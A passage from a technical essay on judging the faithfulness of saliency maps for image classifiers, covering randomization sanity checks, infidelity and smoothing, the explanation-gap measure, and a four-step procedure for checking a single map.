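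Retraining the classifier on the altered images avoids this problem. Kim and colleagues did this, and *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) does it for masking methods. But the new classifier may use different features. If the original network relied on a dog's ears and the map correctly marked them, the new one can learn to use the tail instead, and its accuracy may hardly change.

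### Randomizing the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes a more modest requirement, that a map explaining a trained network should change when random numbers replace the network's learned weights. The usual version of the test randomizes the weights layer by layer, from the output back, and compares each new map with the original. A companion test trains a network on shuffled labels and checks whether its maps differ from those of a normally trained network.

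Adebayo and colleagues found that some popular methods depended on neither the network nor the labels. They compared them to an edge detector, which draws convincing outlines without any network. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) gives the example of a handwritten zero. Many methods produced sensible-looking maps for it, although the network had been trained on random labels and could only guess. Only two of the tested methods fully passed.

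According to Draelos and Carin, the methods that passed the randomization test include plain pixel gradients and Grad-CAM, but not gradient times input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, shows why with a photograph of a bird. The bird's outline stays visible in the gradient-times-input map however many layers are randomized, because the gradient is still multiplied by the image. Gradient times activation could likewise keep some of its pattern when only the head is randomized.

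An accurate method must pass, but passing does not prove that a method is accurate. Grad-CAM passes, yet on combined photographs it put more than a fifth of its map's norm in the strip that could not affect the altered VGG16's output.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that the test is a poor way to rank methods. A map of random noise easily scores high because it never resembles the original. The test therefore favours maps full of noise from shattered gradients over smoothed maps. It can also reward a map for changing when the randomization has hardly affected the network's output. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) adds that the outcome depends on the data. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant that also discards negative gradients at every ReLU) passed its modified checks.

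The choice of similarity measure also matters. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists three that Adebayo and colleagues used, and they can disagree. When *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomized the last linear layer of a vision transformer, the rank correlation fell more steeply than the ordinary correlation.

Whether the map keeps its sign matters even more. Yeh and colleagues randomized the last layer of a ResNet-50 and computed the rank correlation between the old and new maps, where lower is better. With signed values, the correlation was 0.17 for plain gradients and 0.10 for SmoothGrad, so both passed the test and smoothing looked slightly better. With absolute values, it was 0.57 for plain gradients and 0.62 for SmoothGrad, so neither did well and smoothing looked slightly worse.

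### When smoothing makes a map more faithful

Yeh and colleagues turn the idea of removal into a formula. Treat the map $\Phi(x)$ as a list of weights, and let $I$ be a change that one subtracts from the input. The weights predict that the score $f$ will fall by $I \cdot \Phi(x)$. Infidelity is the average squared error of this prediction over a chosen set of changes:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi, x) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I \cdot \Phi(x) - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

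Whether a map counts as faithful depends on the input changes chosen to test it. Yeh and colleagues prove that if each change alters one input by a tiny amount, the raw gradient is the best possible map, so averaging can't improve on it. Averaging may help when the changes are larger.

The next table illustrates this with the two-position head. Each change sets one of the two activations, chosen with equal probability, to zero, and $a_1$ is 1.00 throughout.

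| Weights | $a_2 = 0.99$ | $a_2 = 1.01$ | Mean | Mean after best rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0 | 12.50 | 6.25 | 0.24 |
| Averaged over noise of 0.1 in $a_2$ | 2.59 | 3.58 | 3.09 | 0.42 |
| Averaged over positions | 0.25 | 6.44 | 3.34 | 0.24 |

Averaging over noise halves the mean infidelity. It makes the prediction at 1.01 less extreme but adds error at 0.99, where the raw gradient had none.

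The last column multiplies each map by the factor that best fits the actual drops at that input. This is closer to how people read maps, since software rescales them for display. After this rescaling, the noise average does worse than the raw gradient, so its advantage came from shrinking weights that were too large, not from dividing the credit better. The comparison also depends on the size of the change. If each change lowers one activation by only 0.005 at $a_2 = 1.01$, the raw gradient predicts the result exactly and both averages do not.

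Yeh and colleagues prove two theorems about smoothed maps, which average the maps at nearby inputs. The max-sensitivity of a smoothed map is never higher than the average max-sensitivity at those inputs. For infidelity, the bound is

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi_{\text{smoothed}}, x) \;\le\; \frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}} \times \big(\text{average infidelity of } \Phi \text{ at nearby inputs}\big).$$

$C_1$ is small if the score's response to a change is nearly the same at neighbouring inputs, compared with the size of the map's errors. $C_2$ is at most 1, and it is small if the errors at neighbouring inputs have opposite signs and cancel. The theorem promises an improvement on the neighbours' average only if $C_2 < 1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}$. With $C_1 = 0.01$, for example, $C_2$ must be below 0.8. (The paper allows $C_1$ up to about 0.71, but the factor is positive only if $C_1$ is below 0.25.)

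The theorem also compares the smoothed map's error with the raw map's average error over neighbouring inputs, not with the raw map's error at $x$. Yeh and colleagues say that these two raw-map errors are usually very close, but in the table they are not. At 0.99 the raw gradient has no error, while its average error over the two inputs is 6.25.

Smoothing works well in their own example, a function of two inputs whose gradient alternates between $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ in narrow strips. At the point $(20, 11.9)$ the gradient is $(1, 0)$, which predicts that raising the second input to 15.9 will have no effect, but the function rises from 16 to 18. The average gradient over a large region is about $(0.5, 0.5)$, which correctly predicts a rise of 2. Averaging should remove this sort of overreaction, where the gradient fluctuates quickly while the function climbs steadily, but a head with a single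 threshold doesn't overreact in this way.

The benefit varied on real images. The next table shows the results before and after smoothing for 50 images per data set. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

| Data set and map | Max-sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, gradient | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 |
| MNIST, gradient times input | 0.56 → 0.28 | 2.38 → 1.89 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient times input | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
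| ImageNet, gradient times input | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |

They rescaled each map optimally before computing its infidelity, so the gains don't come from shrinking the weights. But the gain was large only on MNIST. On ImageNet, smoothing made the map about twice as stable but hardly changed its infidelity. The ImageNet map with the lowest infidelity (0.04), which they had constructed by minimising that measure, was also the least stable, with the highest max-sensitivity (1.33).

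When Yeh and colleagues increased the smoothing radius on MNIST from 0.1 to 2.0, max-sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then rose.

They also tested whether low infidelity helps people. They placed a picture of a bird or frog beside a caption and trained one network to rely on the picture and another to rely on the caption. Sixteen people then looked at saliency maps and said which half the network had used.

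| Map | Infidelity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Map that minimises infidelity | 0.00 | 88% |

Yeh and colleagues conclude that infidelity generally agrees with human judgement. But their design gives 32 answers per map, so the first three rows differ by one answer each, and all three are about as good as guessing. SmoothGrad's lower infidelity did not measurably help people. The successful map also had an advantage, because it was built using the left and right halves of the image as the parts to remove.

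Other evidence is mixed. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) found that a method combining SmoothGrad with integrated gradients was consistently faithful for networks of different complexity. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) cites a 2020 result in which smoothing gradient maps reduced their faithfulness. It also describes a proposal to judge methods along the whole curve from the most faithful map to the simplest, which seems sensible because the smoothing radius mattered so much on MNIST.

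### Smoothing as explaining a different network

Mehrpanah and colleagues define faithfulness by closeness to the raw gradient. On their account, smoothing replaces the network $f$ with a surrogate $\tilde f$ and explains that instead. The explanation gap is the squared difference between the two gradients, added up over the data:

$$\mathcal{G}(f, \tilde f) = \int \|\nabla f(x) - \nabla \tilde f(x)\|^2\, dx.$$

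The raw gradient has a gap of zero by definition. For most other methods nobody can compute the gap directly, because the method never writes down its surrogate. Mehrpanah and colleagues therefore use a proxy. They calculate each map's expected frequency, EF, which is the average fineness of the patterns in the map, weighted by their strength. The proxy is how far a method moves this number from its value for the raw gradient:

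$$\Delta\mathrm{EF} = |\mathrm{EF}(\text{raw gradient}) - \mathrm{EF}(\text{map})|.$$

The next table gives the averages over 1,000 images, multiplied by 10,000. The small ReLU network classifies ImageNette images, and the other two classify ImageNet images.

| Method | Small ReLU network | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixel gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.104 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
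| Integrated gradients | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.097 | 0.130 | 0.041 |

For the small network, SmoothGrad lowered the expected frequency from 0.390 to 0.286, which made the map smoother but widened the gap. Mehrpanah and colleagues also trained a version of this network with softplus instead of ReLU. Its raw gradient had an expected frequency of 0.202 and, by definition, no gap. Smoother maps therefore don't always require a surrogate, but the networks that produce them may be less accurate. The researchers stopped training at 60% validation accuracy to keep the comparison fair, and without that limit the smoother networks ended up less accurate.

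The proxy is a weak measure of faithfulness because it ignores location. Shifting a map sideways doesn't change its expected frequency, which Mehrpanah and colleagues count as an advantage. But a map that highlighted the cat instead of the dog would also have a $\Delta$EF of zero if its patterns were equally fine.

It also can't show whether to average over positions. Grad-CAM has by far the largest value for ResNet-50, but HiResCAM produces the same map after that network's last ReLU, so it would get the same value. Most of the difference from pixel-gradient methods is probably because Grad-CAM enlarges a 7 by 7 grid, which can't contain patterns as fine as a pixel gradient's.

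The findings of Yeh and colleagues and of Mehrpanah and colleagues are compatible. In the two-position head, averaging over noise changes the gradient with respect to $a_2$ by 2.30 at each input, which adds 5.29 to each explanation gap. Before rescaling, the same averaging halves the mean infidelity for removal. The averaged map is further from the exact local slope, but on average it predicts the effects of large changes better.

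The explanation gap and infidelity measure faithfulness differently. By the explanation gap, the raw gradient is always faithful, even when it predicts a drop of 5.05 and the score falls by 0.05. By infidelity, it can be perfect for tiny changes but very unfaithful to large ones. Yeh and colleagues are right that stability and fidelity needn't conflict, but they show this only for particular changes and moderate smoothing.

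### Checking a single map

Two maps of the same prediction often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. For an averaged and a position-wise map, four steps help to find out which one to trust:

1. **Identify the head and the quantity differentiated.** Check whether the software uses the raw class score or the probability, and whether the feature maps come before or after the last ReLU. With global pooling and one linear layer, the raw-score maps taken after the ReLU are identical, and there is nothing to choose. With one fully connected layer and no pooling, the position-wise map of the raw score is exact.
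2. **Compare the two maps.** For any other head, compute both from the same layer and the same raw score. Compare them before the final ReLU and rescaling, and note the positions where they differ most or have opposite signs.
3. **Perturb the activations slightly.** Add a little random noise to the chosen layer about 20 times and recompute the position-wise weights. If the weights at a disputed position barely move, averaging has no instability to remove there and only discards detail. If they jump, neither map is reliable yet.
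4. **Remove the disputed positions.** Set all channels at one position to zero, run the head again, and compare the fall in the raw score with the value each map gave that position. Then remove several positions together, in case one makes up for the loss of another. Repeat the test with typical activations instead of zeros, multiplying the weights by the actual change to get the prediction.

Suppose the two-position head is at $(1.00, 1.01)$ and its two maps disagree about the second position. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 keeps switching the hidden unit on and off, so the weight on $a_2$ jumps between 0 and 5. Setting $a_2$ to zero lowers the score by 0.05, whereas the maps predict drops of 5.05 and 3.03. Both maps are wrong at this position, and integrated gradients on the activations are the better choice.
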